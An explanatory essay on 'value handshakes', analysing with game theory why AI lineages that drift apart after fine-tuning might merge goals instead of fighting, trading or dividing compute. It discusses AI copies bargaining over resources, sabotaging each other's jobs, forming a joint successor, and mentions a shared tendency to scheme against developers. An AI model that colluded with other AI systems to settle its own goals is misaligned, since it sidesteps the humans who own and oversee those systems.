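# Merging the goals of AI lineages that have drifted apart

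## What are diverged AI lineages, and what is a value handshake?

A value handshake is a hypothetical agreement between two very capable AI systems with different goals. The two systems replace their separate goals with one compromise goal that partly serves both, instead of fighting over resources or dividing them and going separate ways. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since 2008, mostly as something superhuman AIs might do when they first meet. It also applies to AIs that begin as copies of one another. Developers run many copies of one AI system at once, and later training or experience can change what some of those copies pursue. If whole groups of copies end up with different goals, a handshake is one way they might settle the difference.

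### From copies to lineages

A present-day AI system is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the software that runs them. Copying the parameters copies the AI. Two copies with the same parameters respond to the same input in much the same way, so a natural starting assumption is that they share a goal.

That assumption needs some care, because a goal can refer to the one who holds it. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on identity in AI systems, points out that an AI that takes itself to be its parameters might try to stop anyone from changing them, while one that takes itself to be a character might instead try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. Two copies that each want their own survival want different things. Here, copies share a goal when they want the same state of the world, whichever copy brings it about.

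It is also unclear what counts as one AI. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares AI systems to a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. The other trees still stand if one is cut down, but the grove can also be seen as a single organism. Similarly, "the AI" could mean one conversation, everything that runs on one set of parameters, or a whole family of models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes two standards that people often confuse. The looser standard requires only that two models come from the same pretraining run, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, while the stricter one requires identical parameters. Two copies of a model that are trained differently after pretraining are therefore the same AI only by the looser standard.

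A *lineage* is a group of AI copies and successors that descend from one ancestor and share a line of later training. *Drift* is a change in a lineage's goals caused by later training, specialization or experience.

Suppose a developer builds a general research assistant and supplies copies to a network of hospitals and to a conservation agency. The hospitals train their copies further on medicine, the agency trains its copies on ecosystems, and both lineages continue through several generations. Both still have their ancestor's concern for accurate findings and human welfare, but the medical lineage now puts curing disease first, while the ecology lineage puts restoring wild habitats first. Each places some value on the other's aim. They share a data centre that doesn't have enough computing time for all their projects.

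### How copies come apart

The most direct route is fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. The copies differed only in the mix of answers they were trained on, which went from all one party's to all the other's in steps of ten percentage points. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. In wider experiments with three models, the fine-tuned models leaned further than their training data did on questions the training covered, and leaned the same way, but less strongly, on other questions.

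These are multiple-choice opinions, which are quite different from a goal that an AI acts on for months. The divergence was also partly reversible. Fine-tuning the eleven copies again by the same method, on a roughly balanced mix of answers, brought all of them back to an even score. But with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a balanced mix left the copies close to where they had started.

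Two AI lineages can develop different values without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on each of two popular public datasets, one of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the other of synthetic task instructions. On questions about immigration, the conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. The task instructions raised it by only 0.01 and made answers in favour of immigration more likely. A developer choosing between these datasets would probably not be thinking about immigration.

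Specialization can even change behaviour unrelated to its subject. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned large models such as GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, for instance taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The fine-tuned model became more tolerant of risk and described its own approach as "bold", although the word "risk" appeared nowhere in the data. In a related experiment, the training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, reports the general finding that training on one narrow bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Evans's leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's idea of the character it is playing. So specialization might change the ecology lineage's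 attitude to risk as well as to wetlands, and attitude to risk matters a lot when two parties are choosing between a deal and a fight.

The remaining route is continued learning, for which the evidence is mixed. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, and then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. When every generation started again from the original model, the trait mostly held steady or faded. In one set of 270 such trials, which used free-form documents as training data, it grew in only 12. The trait grew reliably when each generation continued from the last and was trained with DPO to favour the more recent model's answers over the original's. In some of those runs it reached an extreme. Strong growth usually made the models less coherent, which limits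 how far this kind of drift could go unnoticed. These results suggest that a lineage is more likely to drift if its developer keeps building on the latest version than if they go back to the ancestor for each new one.

An AI agent can also change without retraining, through the notes it keeps. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents use these notes to take in feedback and refine their strategies, leaving the underlying model unchanged, but reports that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own notes can turn a mild preference into a strong one, and biases that build up in memory can pull its behaviour away from its original instructions.

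People disagree about whether this last kind of change affects an agent's values. *AI identity is not tied to its model* describes an agent on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to one another, that spent nearly all its time spreading hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. The post concludes that context determines much of what an agent values. A commenter disagrees, arguing that the agent was doing what it thought its user wanted, and that a model with the same training will refuse when a long context steers it towards helping with genocide. The refusals are good evidence that training sets limits, but weaker evidence about how much an agent's values can vary within them. The post's author replies that a willingness to adopt any religion is already enough to bring copies into conflict. Two copies that faithfully serve rival users do conflict, but primarily because their users do.

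### Goals as numbers

The theory of value handshakes describes goals with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, the medical lineage might give 10 to getting all the computing time, 7 to an equal split, and 2 to the ecology lineage getting it all, since the medical lineage still cares somewhat about accurate findings and healthy habitats. The ecology lineage would likewise give 10 to getting all the time itself, 7 to an equal split, and 2 to the medical lineage getting it all.

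When an outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possibility by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the *expected utility*, and an ideally rational agent in the standard theory picks the option with the highest one. Suppose the medical lineage can either toss a coin for all the computing time or accept the equal split:

- Coin toss: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 6
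- Equal split: 1 × 7 = 7

It takes the split, and so does the ecology lineage.

The equal split may still waste something. Perhaps half the machines are better at simulating molecules and the other half at analysing satellite images. If each lineage takes the machines that suit it, both might reach 8. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no change could improve it for one party without making it worse for another, so the split at 7 each is not Pareto optimal. Giving all the computing time to medicine, at 10 and 2, is Pareto optimal because any improvement for ecology would make the outcome worse for medicine. Pareto optimality rules out waste, but a Pareto optimal outcome can still be unfair.

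Present neural networks contain no explicit utility function that scores each possible outcome. To measure a model's values, Bhatia and colleagues asked it 550 questions, collected five answers to each, and had another model judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. This yields an average over answers, which is much looser than a ranking of every possible future. *The Artificial Self* suggests that before someone asks an AI about its preferences, there may be no fact about them for its answer to report. The theory uses utility functions as a simplification because they allow exact statements about what a compromise would be, though how well those statements fit real systems is a separate question.

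### Paperclips and thumbtacks

In the best-known account of a value handshake, *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet.

They could fight, but each has reasons not to. It might lose and be wiped out. Even if it won, it would have used resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks, and the war might leave it too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also do something desperate, and nobody knows how much damage that could do; Alexander's example is triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. Two superintelligences might also both be able to predict who would win, so they would have no need to fight.

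An ordinary peace treaty could give each side half the universe. Alexander thinks superintelligences that trusted each other could do better. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI 40%, they can design a child superintelligence that tries to fill the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, then both overwrite their own programming with the child's. Without having to trade, the child can make paperclips from whatever resources suit paperclips and thumbtacks from the rest. It can also face any third party as a single agent.

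Alexander published this example on 1 April, as one step in a half-joking argument that ends with superintelligences across all possible universes merging into something like God. The example doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, but it leaves out the fact that an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of two goals will not necessarily produce a mix of both.

### Four arrangements

The idea is ten years older than the essay. On 16 July 2008, Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) to SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge, with different kinds of costs for each. He then suggested that two AIs face the same choice and might find merging much more attractive. Less than two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), he gave cases in which two rational AIs would refuse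 the simplest kind of merger.

Taken together, Dai's messages and Alexander's essay contain four different arrangements, which are easy to confuse. For the two research lineages they would look like this:

1. **Trade.** Each lineage keeps its own goal and its own machines, and they exchange favours. The medical lineage lends computing time at night in return for the ecology lineage's data on animal viruses.
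2. **Division of resources.** They split the data centre once and leave each other alone, as in Alexander's half-each treaty.
3. **Each party rewrites its own goals.** Both lineages go on existing, but both now pursue the same compromise between medicine and habitats. Dai suggested this for minds that cannot merge outright, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that each had really made the change.
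4. **A joint successor.** The lineages build a new AI to pursue the compromise and hand over everything they have. This was Dai's main proposal: a third AI that optimizes a weighted average of the two utility functions and receives all of both sides' information and physical assets.

Rewriting and joint succession are both *goal mergers*, because they replace the original goals, whereas trade and division leave those goals unchanged. "Value handshake" is the common name for a goal merger between very capable AIs that would otherwise be rivals. Alexander's version combines elements of rewriting and joint succession, because the parties design a new AI and then overwrite themselves to become it.

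Engineers also talk about merging models when they combine the parameters of two trained networks into one. This process, *parameter merging*, involves no agreement between the networks, unlike a bargain over goals.

Dai also added a caveat, which later retellings tend to leave out, that his argument might seem to assume that intelligence is simply the pursuit of an optimum, a view he had argued against elsewhere. He tentatively suggested that a mind might first complete any goals that don't fit this description, such as answering certain philosophical questions, and that its remaining work might then fit well enough.

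### Strangers and relatives

Alexander's two AIs come from different galaxies and have different makers, and all we know about their goals is that one wants paperclips and the other thumbtacks. The medical and ecology lineages differ from them in several ways.

The two lineages have a similar design. Both came from the same pretraining run, and *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* suggests that such models may share internal concepts and faults, including a tendency to scheme against their developers.

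Their goals overlap. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which gets nothing from a thumbtack, the medical lineage puts some value on nearly everything the ecology lineage does, so its worst outcome in the example above scored 2 and not 0.

Diverged lineages share a history, so each has a fair idea of what the other was like before they separated, because it was like that too. Kulveit illustrates this with an experiment in which you hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make your hands fence. A real fight is hard to start because each side knows too much about the other. Two lineages know less about each other than your hands do, and each further round of separate training makes their old knowledge less reliable.

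The two lineages are also in the same place and under human control, whereas Alexander's AIs each control about a galaxy and have no one above them. Someone else owns the machines the lineages run on, and the hospitals and the conservation agency had their own reasons for training them separately.

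## Why would AI lineages merge their goals rather than fight, trade or divide resources?

Fighting is the easiest alternative to rule out, at least in theory. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the argument about states, but it applies to any two parties that want different things and have a resource they could share.

Suppose lineages A and B both want the same pool of computing time. If they fight, by sabotaging each other's jobs or in some worse way, A wins the whole pool with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting harms A as much as losing a fraction a of the pool would, and harms B as much as losing a fraction b. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

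Now suppose they agree to give A a share x instead. A does better than by fighting if x is more than p − a. B gets 1 − x, which is better than fighting if x is less than p + b. So both do better than by fighting if x is anywhere between p − a and p + b, which is called the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, the amount fighting would waste, so the range exists whenever fighting wastes anything.

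If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and a war would use up 0.1 of the pool from each side's share, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the pool, and B the rest, leaves both better off than fighting, because it divides the 0.2 that war would destroy.

A deal that avoids war can still leave the weaker side with little or nothing. If A would win with probability 0.95, B's expected gain from a war is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so B would rather hand over everything than fight.

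The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like, and that neither prefers a gamble to getting its average value for certain. Fearon thought none of these assumptions especially demanding, but some AIs might violate the last one. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much to this agent as all of it, so it would rather take a 50% chance of everything than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Even two of them would have no reason to fight if the loser of a coin toss would accept the result, because they could toss for the whole prize and avoid the destruction of a war.

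### Why rational parties still fight

Since wars do happen, something must stop the parties from finding a deal in the range, or from keeping it. Fearon gives three reasons that could apply even to rational leaders:

1. **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it can get better terms by misrepresenting them.
2. **Inability to commit.** A deal that both sides prefer to war is out of reach if one of them would later gain by breaking it.
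3. **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes may allow only a few possible settlements, none of which falls inside the bargaining range.

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. States can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. A throne can in principle change hands every year, but nobody seems to have proposed before the Franco-Prussian War that the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, because convention and domestic politics ruled it out. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Both sides should always prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war, since it avoids the damage, unless the loser would go to war anyway.

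Control of a single very powerful AI can't easily be divided the way computing time can, but a goal merger can let rival sides share it. Tomasik's main example is a race between two movements to control the first such AI. Only one movement can win, but a compromise goal for the AI could mix their aims in many different proportions.

Merging helps less with the other two obstacles, information and commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a machine-learning paper, follows Fearon and others in sorting failures of cooperation between self-interested agents mainly into these two kinds. A merger is itself a deal, so either kind of problem could prevent lineages from agreeing to one, just as it could prevent them from agreeing to a peaceful split.

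Fearon's list also covers only rational parties that each act as a single unit. He set aside wars that leaders start because they get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A lineage consists of many copies, perhaps working for many customers, and the copies that start a fight over computing time may not be the ones that lose by it. Intelligence may also help less than one would expect. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a distinct skill that successful learning doesn't automatically bring. It also lists obstacles that Fearon doesn't, such as different notions of fairness and malevolent preferences.

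These obstacles can be present without making a fight likely. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The bargaining range gives two lineages a good reason to look for a deal, but it is poor evidence about whether they would reach one.

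### What an even split wastes

A deal can do more than prevent damage. In Tomasik's example of a race between two movements, deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wildlife habitats. Each movement has a 50% chance of winning. Each values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so each has an expected value of 50, even if the race does no damage.

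Tomasik then supposes that the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals. They would choose the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on, and keep some copies of everything. If this compromise is worth about 60 to each movement, both do better than they would by racing. The numbers are illustrative, but both sides can gain whenever their values aren't exact opposites, because each can give up things that matter less to it than to the other.

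Dividing everything in the same proportion misses this kind of gain. Take Alexander's two AIs, which want paperclips and thumbtacks, and give them 100 units each of two ores. A unit of ore 1 makes 2 clips or 1 tack, while a unit of ore 2 makes 1 clip or 2 tacks. Suppose they split both ores 60–40 in the clip AI's favour:

- The clip AI makes (60 × 2) + (60 × 1) = 180 clips.
- The tack AI makes (40 × 1) + (40 × 2) = 120 tacks.

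If all of ore 1 went into clips and all of ore 2 into tacks, there would be 200 clips and 200 tacks, so both AIs would be better off. A joint successor would make this choice without haggling over ore. If it values a clip at 0.6 and a tack at 0.4, a unit of ore 1 is worth 1.2 as clips and only 0.4 as a tack, and a unit of ore 2 is worth 0.6 as a clip and 0.8 as tacks.

The clip AI might object that it gains only 20 clips while the tack AI gains 80 tacks. It could ask for 20 units of ore 2 as well, which would give each 40 more than the even-handed split.

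| Use of the ores | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both ores split 60–40 | 180 | 120 |
| Ore 1 for clips, ore 2 for tacks | 200 | 200 |
| Ore 1 and 20 units of ore 2 for clips, the rest for tacks | 220 | 160 |

All of the gain comes from the difference between the ores. If every unit of either ore could make either 1 clip or 1 tack, the 60–40 split would give 120 clips and 80 tacks, and no rearrangement could produce more of both.

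A better division, in which one AI takes ore 1 and the other takes ore 2, would work as well as a merger here. But if somebody later finds a third ore or a better way to make tacks from ore 1, that division may no longer be the best one, and the AIs would then have to renegotiate it or accept the waste.

If two lineages divide resources, each also has to make sure that the other keeps to its share. Tomasik considers factions that are about to send probes into space and could either divide the territory or have every probe carry the same compromise "payload". With a common payload, no faction can cheat by colonizing more than its share.

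### Dai's argument for merging over trade

If divisions of resources go out of date, the lineages could keep their own goals and continue trading as circumstances change. In his 2008 message "trade or merge?", Dai gave a reason to expect them to merge instead.

He started with two corporations. If they trade, they have to bargain over terms and enforce a contract for every new deal, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging into one company avoids some of these costs but increases *agency costs*, the losses that arise when people who act on someone else's behalf have interests of their own. A manager may care more about the size of a department than about the company's profits, and the company has to keep paying for supervision. Two corporations may therefore reasonably choose either to trade or to merge.

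Dai argued that for two AIs, trade has the same drawbacks as before, but merging loses its main one. The two build a third AI whose only purpose is the agreed goal, so nobody has to supervise it forever. They only need to check, while building it, that it will pursue that goal. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that whole societies of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

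The argument for merging is that it uses resources once, while trading keeps using them, so its strength depends largely on how long the lineages expect to deal with each other. Suppose trading uses 5 units of each lineage's computing time a year, and merging uses 30 units once. Merging then saves computing time if the lineages would otherwise trade for more than six years. For an AI that plans over billions of years, as Alexander's might, 30 units is negligible. Two lineages that expect their developer to retire them both next year would use less computing time by trading.

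The single check is the weakest part of the argument. Even one check would be difficult with present neural networks, which contain no explicit utility function to inspect. One check would also be enough only if the new AI's goal never changed. Tomasik doubts that a perfect compromise made before the factions spread through space would last, because keeping goals fixed seems very hard in complex systems that keep learning. If the joint successor can drift like its parents, somebody has to keep checking it, so merging would continue to use resources. It might still use fewer than trade, but Dai's comparison would no longer show that it does.

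### What trade without friction would achieve

A more basic objection to the case for merging is that the AIs can reach the outcome in the last row of the table by trading, without building anything or changing either AI's goal. In the 60–40 split, the clip AI holds 60 units of each ore and the tack AI holds 40 of each. If the clip AI swaps 40 units of ore 2 for the tack AI's 40 units of ore 1, it has all of ore 1 and 20 units of ore 2, and makes 220 clips. The tack AI then has 80 units of ore 2 and makes 160 tacks.

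If bargaining takes no time or resources and both parties keep their contracts, they can trade until no further deal would help both of them, and the result is Pareto optimal by definition. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Merging can therefore add at most what trade loses through friction.

Suppose 10% of the ore disappears in the swap, so each AI gives up 40 units and receives 36. The clip AI then makes 212 clips and the tack AI makes 152 tacks. A merger that avoided this loss would yield only 8 more clips and 8 more tacks than trade, compared with 40 more of each than the plain split. Alexander also argues for merging because a merged AI can face a third party as one, but this advantage is also smaller if the two AIs could fully rely on each other, because they could form an alliance instead. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *value handshakes* even defines the handshake as a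 proposed form of trade between superintelligences.

The abilities that would make mergers easy would probably make trade easier too. Two AIs that can verify the goal of a joint successor could instead build a much smaller AI whose only purpose is to enforce their contracts. They would check it once, as in Dai's merger, and each would keep its own goals.

But better enforcement wouldn't remove every obstacle to trade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a problem that economists have studied since the 1980s: when a buyer and a seller don't know how much the other values a good, nothing can guarantee that they will make every trade that would benefit both. Each risks a refusal by asking for better terms, and sometimes their demands are incompatible. Two lineages with separate goals could face this problem whenever they find a new ore, but a joint successor wouldn't have to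 bargain over it.

The parents would still have to negotiate once, over how much each goal should count in the successor. The stakes would be higher than in any ordinary trade, because the parents couldn't make up for a bad bargain in a later trade. Whether merging is worth it depends on how much friction would remain between AIs that are already good at writing contracts, and none of these arguments includes an estimate of that.

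### Less to fight over, and less to gain

The example so far assumes that the clip AI doesn't care about tacks at all. Related lineages usually care somewhat about each other's goals, which affects both the danger of a fight and the value of a merger.

Let s be the value that each lineage places on the other's use of a resource, relative to its own use. It is 0 for lineages whose goals have nothing in common and 1 for lineages with the same goal. The difference between winning and losing a war is then worth 1 − s to each side. As s rises, the same damage from fighting becomes larger relative to what they are fighting over. Fearon makes the same point about states, arguing that the harm from war matters relative to the possible benefits, so it can be large in this sense even when neither side expects much damage.

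The bargaining range now runs from p − a/(1 − s) to p + b/(1 − s). In the example with p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, it widens as the lineages become more alike:

- At s = 0, A's share can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.
- At s = 0.5, it can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.
- At s = 0.8, A would accept anything above 0.1, and B would let A have everything sooner than fight.

Close relatives therefore have much less reason to go to war, but they may also have less reason to merge. If the clip AI values a tack at more than half a clip, it would rather turn a unit of ore 2 into 2 tacks than into 1 clip. If the tack AI likewise values a clip at more than half a tack, it will turn its share of ore 1 into clips. However they divide the ores, they will make 200 clips and 200 tacks, the result both like best, without needing a merger or a contract.

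In this example, AIs that are moderately distant relatives gain the most from merging. At s = 0, moving from the 60–40 split to 220 clips and 160 tacks is worth 40 to each AI. At s = 0.4 it is worth 56, because each AI also values part of the other's improvement. Above 0.5, the AIs would use the ores well without an agreement, so a merger adds nothing.

The threshold depends on how different the resources are. If each ore made only 1.25 of its better product for every 1 of the other, the AIs would have to value each other's products at more than 0.8 before they no longer needed an agreement. The medical and ecology lineages each scored the other's complete control of the data centre at 2 out of 10, so by this rough measure s is 0.2, well below either threshold. They still have something to gain from a merger or a good trade.

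Two lineages that are close now might also expect to drift further apart. They could merge early as insurance, while they still have little to disagree about. Similarly, Tomasik thinks the easiest time to settle who gets what in space is before anyone leaves. The case for merging early is weaker if somebody can reverse the drift, as Liu and colleagues did by fine-tuning their copies again. Where that works, a developer can close a small gap between lineages more easily than the lineages could by negotiating a merger, and doesn't need their agreement.

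## What would the merged AI try to achieve?

In Dai's proposal, the joint successor maximizes a weighted average of its parents' utility functions. If U₁ is the clip AI's utility and U₂ the tack AI's, the successor maximizes the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where the *bargaining weights* w₁ and w₂ determine how much each party's utility counts. The successor could instead, for example, multiply the two utilities or always help the parent that is doing worse. The case for adding the utilities comes from a theorem in welfare economics that is half a century older than Dai's message.

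### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how an impartial planner should combine the preferences of a society's members. His theorem, as Mongin (1994) states it, has three premises:

1. Each member of the society ranks uncertain options by their expected utility.
2. So does the planner.
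3. If every member is indifferent between two options, the planner is indifferent too.

The planner's utility must therefore equal a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b, where each u is one member's utility, each a is a fixed weight, and b is a constant that does not affect any choice.

Under the third premise, two options that are equal for every member must be equal for the planner, so the planner's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. The other premises determine how. For anyone who maximizes expected utility, a fair coin toss between two options has a utility halfway between theirs. This must hold for the planner as well as for every member, and the same goes for any other odds. The only formulas that preserve these in-between values multiply each member's utility by a fixed number and add up the results.

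These three premises still allow negative weights, since a planner who wanted the exact opposite of what one member wants could satisfy them. Two AIs would presumably also insist that if they both prefer one outcome to another, their successor must too, which rules out such planners. Johannes Treutlein points out in a forum comment that if one weight is zero, maximizing the weighted sum guarantees only that no change would help everyone. For example, a successor that puts zero weight on tacks has no reason to make them, even from scrap that is useless for clips. If both weights are positive, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one AI without hurting the other.

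Philosophers have argued over what the theorem implies for ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers may not measure anyone's well-being, in which case their sum doesn't either. This matters less for a merger, because the AIs want the successor to serve their goals, whether or not those goals involve well-being. But the AIs would need a common scale for their utilities. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten changes none of its choices, so "a weight of 0.6" means nothing until the scale is fixed. They would have to bargain over both the scale and the weights.

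### Reading the weights off a picture

A graph also shows why a compromise that wastes nothing maximizes a weighted sum. Suppose again that the clip AI and the tack AI have 100 units of ore 1 (2 clips or 1 tack per unit) and 100 units of ore 2 (1 clip or 2 tacks per unit) between them. Each plan they could follow is a point on the graph, with clips on the horizontal axis and tacks on the vertical axis. If they can also choose between plans at random, they can reach, on average, any point on the straight line between two others. The set of reachable points therefore has no dents. Its outer edge runs from 300 clips and no tacks, through 200 of each, to 300 tacks and no clips.

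All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line outwards until it is about to leave the set. Because the set has no dents, every point on the outer edge has some line that touches the set there without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses this argument to prove that a policy for a jointly owned machine is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. (His definition of "Pareto optimal" is the weaker one, which allows weights of zero.)

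In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor explains that anyone who knows which outcome the parties chose can also work backwards to how much each of them counted. The resulting weights can be awkward. The earlier deal gave the AIs 220 clips and 160 tacks. On that part of the edge, each extra clip means 2 fewer tacks, so a clip must count twice as much as a tack, and the weights are 2/3 for clips and 1/3 for tacks.

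| Outcome | Clips | Tacks | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything into clips | 300 | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| The deal | 220 | 160 | 196 | 200 |
| Each ore into its better product | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Everything into tacks | 0 | 300 | 120 | 100 |

A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would never carry out the deal, because 200 of each scores higher. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 it might, but making 300 clips and no tacks would score just as high, and the tack AI would never have agreed to that. Critch lists this among the open problems for his approach. The weights can select a straight stretch of the edge without selecting a point on it, and some points on that stretch may leave one party worse off than no deal would. He suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves.

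### Agreeing before the facts are known

In *If you don't know the name of the game*, Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI on LessWrong, considered parties who don't yet know what they will bargain over, or who will bargain many times. Standard formulas for a fair deal can then fail to be Pareto optimal overall, even though each individual deal is. The solutions that are Pareto optimal overall all maximize a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, with the same weights in every deal.

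For example, suppose the two AIs expect a shipment of 100 units of ore, which is equally likely to be ore 1 or ore 2. If neither gets anything without a deal, the two best-known bargaining formulas, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, would both split either ore evenly. The clip AI would make 100 clips from its half of ore 1 or 50 from its half of ore 2, for an average of 75, and the tack AI would likewise average 75 tacks. But if they agree now to maximize the equally weighted sum, the whole shipment becomes 200 clips if it is ore 1 and 200 tacks if it is ore 2. Each AI then expects an average of 0.5 × 200 = 100. One of them will get nothing, so the plan works only if both keep to it after the ship arrives.

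Dai has described the merged goal in Armstrong's argument as a weighted sum plus a tie-breaker, a rule for choosing among outcomes with the same total. The table shows why the tie-breaker is needed. When the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the tack AI gets its 160 tacks only because of the tie-breaker.

The post *A fungibility theorem* restates Armstrong's result as advice to a single person with several values, who should maximize the expectation of a linear combination of them. Its commenters argued over whether one set of weights is enough. Weights chosen because they lead to a good outcome among today's options might be wrong for a different set of options. This is a danger for merging AIs. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 200 clips and 200 tacks when there are two kinds of ore, but if there turns out to be only one kind, the same weights can leave the tack AI with nothing.

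### When the sum gives one side everything

Suppose there are 100 units of a uniform ore, each of which makes either 1 clip or 1 tack, and each AI's utility is simply the number of its own product. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

- All clips: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- 60 clips and 40 tacks: (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 40) = 52
- All tacks: 0.4 × 100 = 40

The successor makes only clips. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and with equal weights it would be indifferent between all mixes. So Alexander's child superintelligence, with its 60–40 mix, can't come from giving weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the goals of two AIs that simply count their products.

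The same problem came up in the discussion of another LessWrong post, *Gains from trade*. The post recommends that agents who expect to meet again put their utility functions on a common scale, add them, and both maximize the total. On this view, an agent in a trade is really offering to copy the other's goals into its own. Participants observed that when both utilities are linear in resources, maximizing the sum almost always gives all the resources to one agent's goals. One of them suggested a bargaining formula that can divide the resources between both.

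A mix can result when the parties have *diminishing returns*, meaning each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. Let x be the clip AI's share of the ore, and suppose each AI's utility is the natural logarithm of its own share. The successor then maximizes 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x). At the best x, moving a little ore to either side doesn't help, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. The shares match the weights here because the utilities are logarithmic. If each utility is instead the square root of the share, the same weights give the clip AI about 69% of the ore.

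The medical and ecology lineages probably have diminishing returns. The medical lineage would spend its first thousand hours of computing on its best drug idea and its last thousand on a much worse one. A merged AI with reasonable weights would therefore do some medical work and some ecology work. Diminishing returns are less plausible for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, since the billionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first.

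AIs without diminishing returns could instead use a lottery, with a 60% chance that all the ore becomes clips and a 40% chance that it all becomes tacks. An AI that just counts its product values this as much as a 60–40 split. Or they could write a fixed share into the successor's goal. This wastes nothing if the ore is uniform, but it can be wasteful in other situations. If the successor in the shipment example had to make equal numbers of clips and tacks, it would make about 67 of each from either ore, when each parent could have expected 100 of its own product.

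### Sixty per cent or nothing

In the second of his 2008 messages, Dai gave an example where only the lottery works. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product takes up at least 60% of the universe they can reach, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or agree to the obvious peace treaty of taking half each.

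Suppose a joint successor would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that one, and an 80% chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that one instead. If it weights the two goals equally, pursuing paperclips scores 0.45 and pursuing staples scores 0.40, so the successor pursues paperclips and the staple AI gets nothing. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Dai says an AI in that position should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success.

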